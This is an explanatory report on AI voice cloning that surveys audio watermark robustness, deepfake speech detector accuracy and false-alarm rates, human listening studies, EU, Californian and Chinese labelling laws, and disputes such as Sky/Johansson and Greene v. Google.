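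Using a watermark to identify the account that generated a clip raises the risk of a false match. If a company has assigned different 16-bit messages to 1,000 accounts, the chance that an unmarked clip exactly matches one of them is 1,000 / 65,536, or 1.5%. AudioSeal reduces this risk by separately checking whether a mark is present before it reads the message.

The bits decoded from real audio don't always behave like coin tosses. When San Roman and colleagues ran the decoder of another scheme, WavMark, on 10,000 genuine clips, its scores centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, which favoured zeros. If each bit came out as zero 60% of the time and the company's message was all zeros, the chance of at least 14 matches would be 1.8%, almost nine times the theoretical figure. A company should therefore measure its false positive rate on genuine recordings before it accuses anyone.

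### Compression and re-recording

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of audio watermarks. It marked 20,000 clips from each of two speech collections with three schemes, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, and tried 15 kinds of alteration. On unaltered clips, every scheme could keep both missed marks and false matches below 1%. Several kinds of compression removed marks but left the speech sounding good. Noise removed marks more often from women's voices than from men's, so a mark on Nora's clone might be slightly less durable than one on a male narrator's.

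O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested five schemes on 200 five-second clips of studio speech. The table shows the share of marked clips the schemes detected while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

| Change to the audio | AudioSeal | Timbre | WavMark | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
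| Opus compression, common in internet calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Room echo | 96% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| Noise 10 decibels below the speech | 100% | 85% | 0% | 91% | 2% |
| A low-bitrate neural speech codec | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| A neural noise-removal attack, mildest setting | 4% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The good results for Opus seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that it removed many marks. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues set the detector's threshold using unaltered audio, as a real platform would probably have to. O'Reilly and colleagues reset it for each kind of alteration, which shows the best result a detector could achieve if the alteration were known. The table therefore overstates how well detectors would work in practice, which makes the near-zero results more worrying.

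Playing a clip aloud and recording it again adds echo, background noise and the microphone's limitations together. The tests in the table apply these effects separately, so they probably understate the damage. Echo can also destroy the message while leaving the mark detectable. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four schemes on speech, music and everyday sounds. With clearly audible echo, AudioSeal decoded 87% of bits correctly but recovered the complete message from only 22% of clips. A platform could still have recognised many of those clips as generated, but the company would have struggled to trace the customer.

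### Speech that software regenerates

MP3 compression keeps an approximation of the original sound wave. A neural codec instead reduces speech to a compact code and generates new audio from it. Its designers want the code to leave out anything listeners won't notice, which includes most watermarks. A clip can therefore lose its watermark on an ordinary platform even if nobody tries to remove it.

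In Özer and colleagues' tests, none of the four watermarking schemes' messages survived one neural codec intact. The researchers then retrained two schemes with neural codecs among the edits applied during training, but still recovered no complete messages after that codec. They conclude that watermarks and codecs compete for the same space, and expect codecs to defeat watermarking if both keep improving.

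That argument applies to marks in details that a codec discards. Several papers from 2026 put the mark in features that the codec has to keep. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) adds it to a codec's internal representation of the sound. This mark fades more gradually than AudioSeal's or WavMark's when the same codec processes a clip repeatedly, and it survives a codec not used in training. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) uses a similar approach and finds a trade-off between robustness and fidelity to the original audio.

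*DuraMark* (2026) hides the mark in the timing of the speech as the system generates it. Its detection rate stayed above 95% in tests with four neural codecs and several other programs that rebuild speech. *SSTMark* (2026) marks the semantic content, using speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. If that changes the wording, the method might suit a customer-service agent but not a novel.

These results weaken the prediction that codecs will always defeat watermarks, but the developers of each new scheme chose the tests themselves. Even simple cropping can give very different results. In *CRAW* (2026), AudioSeal scored 0.995 on two kinds of cropping and 0.101 on a third. *StreamMark* (2026) reports 99.97% accuracy for its own mark after cropping removed 70% of the audio. An independent test of all the new schemes on the same recordings would be more informative than another comparison by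 a developer.

### Secret detectors and public checks

People who know how a detector works can attack it more effectively. With full access to the detectors, Liu and colleagues could remove the marks from every scheme they tested without ruining the sound, and could often make genuine recordings look marked. A politician could use a forged mark to dismiss a real recording as AI-generated. San Roman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the trained detector secret, though Meta has released AudioSeal's detector for anyone to download. A company that wants to rely on AudioSeal should train its own private version.

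But Nora needs some way to check a clip. A website could check it for her without revealing the detector, though an attacker could learn from the results too. Liu and colleagues found that the watermarks held up well against attackers who could submit only a limited number of clips, but not against those who could make thousands of attempts. A public checking tool with a daily limit would help Nora more than a secret detector, though it would be somewhat less secure.

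### Europe's new marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to the company that provides an AI system and to whoever uses it. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated audio in a machine-readable form that is as robust and reliable as is technically feasible, given costs and the state of the art. A provider whose mark is removed by a neural codec can argue that nobody could have done better, but that argument will weaken if outside tests confirm the 2026 results.

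An amending law gave some providers more time to comply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August had to comply from that date.

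Under Article 50(4), businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, with a lighter duty for satire and fiction. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that this duty had no grace period. An agency in Copenhagen that advertised with Nora's clone would therefore have had to label the advertisement from 2 August. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but nobody has to label content published before the duties began.

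The European Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One part covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labels on deepfakes and some text, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says the final code dropped some of the first draft's prescriptions but added technical detail. A company that doesn't follow the code must still meet the legal duty in some other way.

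### California's and China's rules

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in generated audio, images and video, and to offer a free tool that can detect it. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, directly or through a link. The act lets providers limit access to the tool for security reasons, so a daily limit on checks could be lawful. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show users what they find. That should make signed metadata much more useful, because few listeners will inspect a file themselves.

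China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both a hidden label and a noticeable one. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken announcement or a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. A service can supply audio without this label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell the public when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

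| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must add a hidden mark | Providers of systems that generate content | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Online services that generate content |
| Notice to the audience | Required for deepfakes | Provider must offer users the option | Generally required where content could mislead |
| Duty on platforms to look for marks | Not in Article 50 | From January 2027 | Yes |

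None of these laws would have protected Nora's father from a caller using her voice. A scammer can use an open-weight model that adds no mark, and ordinary phones don't check for one. Without a mark, software would have to judge whether the voice sounds artificial.

### Origin without consent

Suppose Nora's publisher uses the same cloning service for the correction she agreed to and the diet-pill advertisement she didn't. Both clips carry the same kind of mark. The marks accurately show that the service generated the speech, and perhaps which account requested it, but not whether Nora agreed to either use.

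Signed metadata could include a statement that Nora had consented. The signature would prove who made the statement and that nobody had altered it, but the publisher could sign a false one. If the company kept a recording of Nora's spoken consent with the account that made the clone, an investigator could trace the mark to that account and compare what she agreed to with what the publisher generated.

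A platform that treated every mark as a sign of wrongdoing would harm people who use clones lawfully. It might remove Nora's corrected audiobook, or a video by a patient who speaks through a clone of his own voice. It would also miss a stolen voice generated by a model that adds no mark. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media address consent separately from labeling. In addition to the labeling requirement, they require services that edit voices to remind users to get the speaker's separate consent.

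## Detecting cloned speech by software and by ear

If a clip has no watermark, people have to judge it by its sound, either by listening or by running a detector, which is software that scores how likely speech is to be artificial. The best detectors now make far fewer mistakes than people do in tests on clean recordings. Detectors do much worse on recordings from social media, and when clones are rare, most of the clips that even an accurate detector flags are real.

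### What a detector learns

Developers train a detector on recordings labelled as genuine or generated. The detector scores each recording, and the training program adjusts the detector's settings to bring the scores closer to the labels. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition of the best-known public contest for such detectors. Contestants received 18,797 genuine clips and 163,560 fakes from eight speech generators. The organisers then tested the detectors on about 680,000 clips that included new speakers and 16 new types of attack. Some of the people who made the fakes had first practised against other detectors, as a determined fraudster might.

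The review *Deepfake Media Forensics* distinguishes faint distortions that a generator leaves in the signal from more complex features of speech. One signal-level method measures how the frequencies in a recording interact, on the assumption that genuine recordings contain more non-linear interactions. Detectors are not told which traces to look for, and different generators leave different traces, so a detector trained on old generators can miss speech from a new one.

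A detector can also learn to rely on irrelevant clues. If the fakes in its training data happened to begin with less silence than the genuine clips, it could score well just by measuring silence. Delgado and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* that detectors could score almost perfectly on many research datasets by using such clues. Wang and colleagues trimmed the silence from both ends of their test clips, which removes one such clue.

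### How to read an equal error rate

Someone has to set a threshold before a detector's score can be used to decide whether a clip is cloned. Suppose a detector scores clips from 0 to 100, with higher scores for speech that seems artificial, and a tester tries it on 100 genuine clips and 100 clones.

| Flag clips that score at least | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Clones missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 20 |
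| 70 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 15 | 2 |

A lower threshold catches more clones but also flags more genuine speakers. At a threshold of 70, both error rates are 6%, which is this detector's equal error rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

In ASVspoof 5, two detectors that had worked well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the supplied training data reached 8.6%, and the best entry that could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models reached 2.6%.

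The measure does not reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold in advance, as a bank must, because the tester sets it afterwards, knowing which recordings are fake. At a threshold that the organisers had calculated beforehand, the winning detector would have accepted every fake, because its scores were on a different scale. Rescaling the scores can fix this, but the bank would need labelled recordings that resemble its own calls.

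### Recordings found in circulation

Laboratory fakes may not resemble the clips people come across online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site. Three research detectors that had been almost perfect on an older laboratory test had equal error rates between 43% and 55% on these clips, where 50% is chance. The best of eight commercial detectors was 89% accurate and missed 16% of the fakes. Retraining on part of the collection raised the best research detector's accuracy to 86%, so outdated training data probably caused much of the problem.

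Background music lowered the retrained detectors' accuracy by 18% and made them miss more fakes, so a scammer could benefit from adding it. Accuracy was also 7% lower for languages other than English.

The result for commercial detectors may overstate their accuracy. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if something else about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. A fake that those detectors missed was therefore less likely to be counted as an error.

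Detectors did even worse on a newer collection. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms in 14 languages. One detector's equal error rate was 0.15% on a 2019 laboratory test, 7.25% on English recordings from YouTube and 49.4% on the new clips, about the same as guessing. The other ten research detectors had error rates between 40% and 50% on the new clips. Choosing better training data lowered the error to 28%, still far too high for practical use.

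The results varied widely by language. One detector had an equal error rate of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80% in French, so it tended to rate real French speech as more likely to be fake than cloned French speech. The samples in both languages were small, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a detector in a language it hasn't been tested in. Li and colleagues also labelled some clips as fake because the words clearly did not fit the speaker's known views, so a few of those clips may be human impersonations rather than cloned speech.

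### Phone calls and compression

Cloned speech in a phone call goes through more processing than a laboratory file. A fraudster may play it through a loudspeaker or feed it directly into the call, and the phone network then compresses it. Each step can distort the traces that detectors use. When Delgado and colleagues trained detectors on audio that had gone through these steps, accuracy improved by 39% in a laboratory setup and 57% on a real-world benchmark. Training on this audio helped more than using a larger model.

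*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that heavy compression raised one detector's error from 0.3% to 8% on laboratory speech, and from 8% to 25% on recordings found online. With a neural codec, the error on the online recordings rose to 43%. Training on codec-processed speech can help, but the detector may then treat traces of the codec as a sign of fakery and flag genuine speech that has only been compressed. Tests with *AUDDT*, a toolkit that covers 28 datasets, also showed that a widely used detector often flags genuine speech after harmless processing.

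Video meetings cause similar problems because conferencing software both compresses speech and suppresses noise. *RTCFake* (2026) provides 600 hours of speech sent through such platforms for training and testing. Most detectors analyse a complete file, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), but an employee on a call needs a warning before sending money.

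### Vendors' claims and a private test

Companies that sell detectors routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own test sets, according to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. For a fairer comparison, Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, keeps the answers private and scores every detector on the same 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine and half produced by about 25 speech generators.

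Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the benchmark's results of 29 October. Their company's two ARCAS detectors came first, with three errors each. Thirteen of the 28 systems exceeded 95% accuracy, up from two of eight in May. Most of the detectors that anyone can download did little better than chance.

Some well-known products also did badly at their default settings. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis. Neither figure has changed since June, so they may not describe the companies' current products.

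The Podonos test is better evidence than a vendor's own figures, but it is much easier than detecting cloned speech on a real phone call. Podonos has prepared two telephone versions of the clips but has not yet published results for them. The genuine speech comes from three public collections that developers often use for training, so detectors may recognise it unusually easily. Most vendors run their detectors themselves and submit the answers. Resemble AI, which led the first two rankings, makes one of the speech generators in the test and has paid or partnered with Podonos to evaluate Resemble's speech software.

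Another ranking, DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, put Resemble AI's detector first with 96.7% accuracy. The detector wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine clips. The most useful test would be on recordings in circulation, but there appear to be no public results of this kind for the newest commercial detectors.

### What listeners can hear

Nora Feld's father has no detector on his phone, so he can only judge by ear whether a voice is hers and whether the speech is real. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones of 220 speakers. Listeners usually took a clone and the real speaker for the same person, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In a scam call, the first judgment may be enough to deceive him, because a father who recognises his daughter's voice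 has little reason to ask whether it is real.

Earlier results were slightly better. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked 529 people to pick out generated speech in English or Mandarin. Participants spotted 73% of the fakes, did equally well in both languages, and improved only slightly after hearing examples. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found in experiments with 2,215 people that fake speeches were harder to recognise when the voices were generated by software than when they were recorded by voice actors.

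AI-generated faces can seem more real than photographs of actual faces. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices. They did not find it overall, but listeners tended to label clones as human, and a few clones seemed more real than the people they copied. The researchers had made these clones cheaply from small amounts of speech.

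The largest listening study suggests that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game with fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but they correctly identified only 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, and players caught 61.3% of them.

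Suspicion may explain only part of the drop. The genuine clips in the 2026 game may have been harder to judge because they included recordings found online, while the earlier study used an older laboratory collection. The players were also volunteers who expected to hear fakes.

Practice seems to help a little, if at all. Players got 67% of clips right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but some of the weaker players may have stopped early, which would raise the later average. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers. None of these studies appears to test people on a close relative's voice over a phone line. People know a close relative's voice better than a stranger's, but they may be too frightened during a scam call to listen carefully.

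### Why most alarms would be false

Many tests use roughly equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, but almost every phone call is genuine. Suppose a network carries a million calls, 1,000 of which use a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls.

- True alarms: 95% × 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 5% × 999,000 = 49,950

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, or 1.9%. Genuine calls outnumber clones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the clones do. Half of the alarms would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged only about one genuine call in 1,050.

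The table repeats the calculation with error rates from Selvarajan and colleagues and from Müller and Choong.

| Who or what judges the calls | Clones caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 996 | 6,993 | 12.5% |
| Pindrop | 963 | 61,938 | 1.5% |
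| Human listeners | 712 | 358,641 | 0.2% |

These figures are optimistic for the software, because the clips had not gone through a phone network. They were also short, averaging 4.8 seconds, and a five-minute call contains about 60 pieces of that length. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a genuine call is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

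Even the leading detector could then do about as badly as the one in the example. A company can reduce the problem by combining scores from the whole call, but the warning will come later.

### Acting on an alarm

A phone company that cut off every flagged call in the example would disconnect 49,950 genuine callers to stop 950 clones. It could show a warning instead, but customers would soon ignore warnings that were wrong 98% of the time. A call without a warning could still come from a human mimic or one of the 50 clones the detector missed.

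A bank can reduce the share of false alarms by checking only risky calls, such as requests to pay a new recipient. If 5% of those calls were fake, the rate that the organisers of ASVspoof 5 assumed for clips, half of the example detector's alarms would be correct. The bank could then ask flagged customers to approve the payment in its app, which takes an honest customer a minute. A bank that already requires this approval for every risky payment may gain little from a detector.

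An alarm from detection software, like a watermark, doesn't indicate whether the voice's owner consented to the cloning. A bank could therefore mistake a patient who speaks through a clone of his own voice for a fraudster.

Detectors are more useful when people have already picked out suspicious recordings. Journalists and fact-checkers used TrueMedia.org in 2024 to check clips they doubted, and about 39% of the labelled audio files that Chandra and colleagues collected were fake. At that share, about 92% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. A platform that scanned every upload would find a much smaller share of fakes, so its staff would need to review alarms before removing anything.

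In court, an alarm from this detector does not mean there is a 95% chance that a recording is fake. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a clone as a genuine recording (95% / 5%), so:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × 19

If other evidence makes a fake and a genuine recording equally likely, the alarm raises the chance of a fake to 95%. If the odds of a fake were 1 to 999 beforehand, the alarm raises the chance to only 1.9%. An expert should therefore report how strongly the test result supports each explanation, and leave the other evidence to the judge or jury.

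The expert also needs error rates from recordings similar to the disputed one, and must be able to explain the result. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) argues that a neural detector's internal numbers cannot provide that explanation. It studies simpler voice measurements that remain stable after compression, but treats them as supporting evidence rather than a standalone detector.

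### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

In April 2024 the FTC named four winners in a contest for ways to protect people from voice cloning. Biometric Update's *Pindrop, Veridas raise biometric defenses against voice fraud* reports that three smaller entrants shared $35,000 and that Pindrop, which sells detection software to call centres, also won. Pindrop's detector later wrongly flagged 6.2% of genuine clips in the Podonos test, so the win did not show that the detector was accurate enough for everyday calls.

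The FTC's *The Challenge* explains that the smaller winners took different approaches. OmniSpeech's AI Detect looks for differences between genuine and synthetic voices, so it can also raise false alarms. OriginStory authenticates a human voice at the time of recording. That could help Nora prove that a new recording is genuine, but as with signed metadata, the absence of proof would be little evidence that a recording is fake.

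DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, is designed to prevent cloning rather than detect it. It adds distortions to a recording that people cannot hear but that make the voice harder to clone. Nora's publisher could apply it to her next audiobook if the protection survived compression, but anyone with a clean copy of an audiobook she has already sold could still clone her voice from that.

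## Uses that the rules do not clearly cover

The rules described so far work best when someone clones an identifiable person's voice, publishes the result and uses software that a company still controls. Some uses don't fit that pattern. A voice may resemble Nora Feld's even though nobody cloned hers, or a model may be trained on her recordings but never sound like her. A stranger may clone her voice on a home computer or speak in her voice during a live call. She may also consent to a clone and later change her mind.

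### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices in September 2023. One of them, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Johansson then said that Altman had twice approached her about licensing her voice and that she had declined.

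OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a timeline that favours the company. Casting directors advertised in May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions within a week. The chosen actors recorded in June and July, before Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September about becoming a sixth voice. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* reports that the agent of the actress behind Sky said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. In brief test recordings, the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

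Researchers at Arizona State University compared OpenAI's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, according to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but about a dozen were closer, and the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson. Another expert found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). These tests cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the resemblance.

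Intent matters because the *Midler* rule covers deliberate imitation. Unlike Ford's agency, OpenAI seems to have recorded its actress before it approached Johansson. Altman's post would still have helped Johansson argue that OpenAI was exploiting the resemblance. No court has considered the question, because OpenAI withdrew Sky after her lawyers asked how the company had made it. Johansson said OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to withdraw the voice, according to Fortune (2024).

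The unnamed actress may have lost the most. OpenAI says it pays its voice actors for as long as its products use their voices, so withdrawing Sky may have ended her payments, although nobody had shown that she imitated anyone. A broad right against soundalikes would put more actors in her position. The NO FAKES Act's limit for coincidental resemblance would not have helped OpenAI, because Johansson is famous and her voice is valuable. The company would have had to argue that listeners could not readily identify Sky as Johansson.

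### David Greene's suit against Google

Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. David Greene, who presented NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, says the male host has his voice and mannerisms. He sued Google in a California court on 23 January 2026. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

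In *Greene v. Google* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026), Greene's lawyers rely partly on a test by a forensic company, which they say gave a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had used his voice in training. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, so the rating is not a probability. Other NPR hosts' voices showed little or no similarity to the artificial voice, which makes a shared public-radio speaking style a less likely explanation. But an actor who happened to sound like Greene could produce the same score.

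The complaint also argues that NotebookLM could not have produced Greene's voice unless his voice was in its training data. That is wrong, because cloning systems can imitate people who were not in their training data, and a hired actor may sound like him. The lawyers also make an allegation that does not depend on this argument, that Google deliberately imitated Greene "regardless of the precise technical means used".

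Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about copied recordings, which copyright law governs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court. Judge Charles Breyer found that Greene's claims concern the voice that NotebookLM produces, and that *Midler* protects against imitation generally, not only by human performers. Coats reported on 29 October that the state judge had since rejected Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint fails legally even if its allegations are true. The case can now proceed, but no court has ruled on whether Google copied or imitated Greene's voice.

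Greene could still lose if Google proves that it hired an actor with a similar natural voice. Judge Noonan read California's publicity statute as covering only a person's own voice, and Greene's other publicity claim would probably require deliberate imitation. Google's instructions to the actor would therefore be better evidence than another similarity score. Lawmakers could require companies that sell artificial voices to keep their casting instructions and a list of source recordings. Those records would help a presenter whose voice a company had copied and protect an actor who happens to sound like someone else.

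### Voices blended from many speakers

A company can make a resemblance harder to prove by mixing several people's voices. Kokoro, a small open-weight speech model, launched with a default voice that was an equal mix of two others. One way to blend voices is to average their speaker embeddings. If n embeddings all have length 1 and any two of them have a similarity of c, the blend's similarity to each contributor is:

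similarity = √[(1 + (n − 1) × c) / n]

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, compared pairs of real recordings. The average similarity was 0.09 for two different people and 0.66 for two recordings of one person. With c = 0.09, the formula gives:

| Voices in the blend | Similarity to each contributor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.33 |

By this measure, a blend of two voices could pass for either person, but a blend of five would score below most genuine pairs from one speaker, three-quarters of which scored at least 0.57. Actual blended speech would probably score lower, because cloning systems do not reproduce embeddings perfectly.

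Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act both protect a "readily identifiable" person, so neither would clearly cover a blend of ten narrators that sounds like none of them. SAG-AFTRA's contract for audio commercials might cover it, because its definition of a replica depends on how the program was made. In a proposed class action, the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians make the related complaint that the music service Suno extracts and exploits musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

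Ethovox's licence is a better model than a test of whether a speaker can be recognised. The actors shared revenue according to the hours they recorded, whether or not anyone could hear them in the result. Under a similar rule for blended voices, a company would have no financial reason to keep adding voices until nobody is recognisable.

### Training that never produces an imitation

Suppose a developer trains a general speech model on Nora's audiobook, and nobody ever uses the model to imitate her. The model has learned a little about pronunciation and pacing from her work, but the replica laws don't apply because there is no digital replica. Copyright law comes closest to covering this use, but the publisher probably owns the recording, and because Lovo went bankrupt, the court in that company's case did not decide whether training infringes copyright.

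In a footnote to his ruling for Greene, Breyer wrote that federal copyright law would override Greene's unfair-competition claim if that claim rested on the copying itself. Copyright law could therefore block a state claim by a narrator like Nora, even if she owns no copyright to sue under.

Illinois's biometric privacy law may be more useful. It requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A developer that computes a speaker embedding for every narrator appears to risk liability, but one that only feeds audio and text into the model can argue that it never extracted a voiceprint. MediaPost reported on 4 August that Google and Meta had asked federal judges to dismiss suits over voices used in AI development. The outcome is not yet clear.

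Another suit relies on company law. On 11 November an Alphabet shareholder sued 13 directors and officers, alleging that the company had extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the shareholder also accuses the board of ignoring warnings of a "tidal wave of litigation". The shareholder sued on Alphabet's behalf, so any damages would normally go to the company, not the speakers.

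A collective licence would be more practical than asking every speaker, but it would not pay individuals much. If developers paid $10 per hour of recordings, a five-million-hour collection would cost $50 million and Nora would earn $110 for her eleven hours. European copyright law is cheaper for developers because it generally permits automated analysis of works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. Nora may have signed the right to opt out over to her publisher.

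### Open-weight models on private computers

Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they pass on the licence and its notices. The licence has no terms about whose voice a user may clone. Its copyright grant is irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot cancel it because someone has cloned Nora's voice.

A stricter licence would help only a little. The licence for the trained version of F5-TTS, another open-weight model, forbids commercial use, but its developers chose that term because of restrictions on their training data. Only the licensor could normally enforce it, and would rarely know what happens on a private computer. Withdrawing a model does not work well either. Microsoft removed the code for its VibeVoice speech model from its public page in September 2025 after finding unintended uses, but people had already made copies,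 which the model's licence allowed them to share.

Consent checks and watermarks are easy to avoid. Resemble AI's open-weight Chatterbox model watermarks its output by default, but users control the program that adds the watermark, so they can switch it off. A model can instead learn to produce watermarked speech directly. This makes the watermark harder to switch off, though further training might weaken it.

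From January 2027, California will bar sites that distribute models from knowingly offering a generative system that lacks the disclosures state law requires. The same law requires large providers to revoke a user's licence within 96 hours of learning that the user has disabled these disclosures, but it is hard to see how a provider could do that under Apache 2.0. The NO FAKES Act would not cover general-purpose models like these, or a listener who clones Nora at home to hear a favourite book in her voice.

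There are also good reasons to let people run voice-cloning models on their own computers. A patient with a private copy keeps his cloned voice if a company goes bankrupt, and his recordings never leave his computer. Restricting downloads would hurt him but wouldn't stop a fraudster from using an old copy. It makes more sense to focus regulation on people who publish or profit from a clone, even though this leaves private cloning largely unregulated.

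### Live conversion and spoken agents

Live conversion software changes a person's voice while they are talking. A spoken AI agent generates its own replies and speaks them during the conversation, sometimes in a cloned voice. Neither has to leave a recording. If a shop's telephone agent used Nora's voice, a customer might recognise her but have no clip to send her, and Nora would have no recording to identify in a takedown notice under the NO FAKES Act.

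Collecting evidence can also be a problem. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it, so the customer might need the shop's permission to record proof that it was using Nora's voice without her consent.

The American consent rule for artificial voices would not apply when customers call the shop, because it covers only calls a company makes. In the EU, people must normally be told when they are talking to an AI voice agent. A human caller using live voice conversion is not an AI agent, but a business might still have to disclose the altered voice as a deepfake. In 2024 the FCC proposed that callers disclose AI-generated voices at the start of a call. Honest companies would follow such a rule, but a fraudster calling Nora's father would not. The rule also would not require Nora's consent.

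Disabling the voice is the better remedy for hosted services. The company that supplies the shop's agent can switch off Nora's clone, which would stop future calls in her voice through that service. It could also record which account used which clone, and when, without storing what anyone said. Congress could extend the bill's takedown procedure to clones that are still in use, so Nora would not have to find a recording first.

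A general ban on live voice conversion would go too far. Some people disguise their voices in online games to avoid harassment, and they can do so without imitating anyone in particular. The rule should depend on whether the software copies the voice of an identifiable person who has not agreed.

### Removing a speaker from a model

If Nora withdraws consent, a company can delete her clone, but a general model may still be able to imitate her. Kim and colleagues found that retraining such a model without a person's recordings barely affects its ability to clone that person's voice. They retrained VoiceBox, a speech model designed at Meta, without ten of its speakers. When given reference recordings of those ten people, the retrained model produced clones with a similarity of 0.687, compared with 0.708 before retraining.

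A company that wants its model to stop imitating Nora must therefore train it not to. Kim and colleagues call their best method teacher-guided unlearning. The original model reads a text aloud without a reference recording, which produces a random voice. A copy of the model then receives Nora's recording with the same text and learns to produce that random voice instead of hers. The copy is also trained to imitate other speakers so that it keeps that ability.

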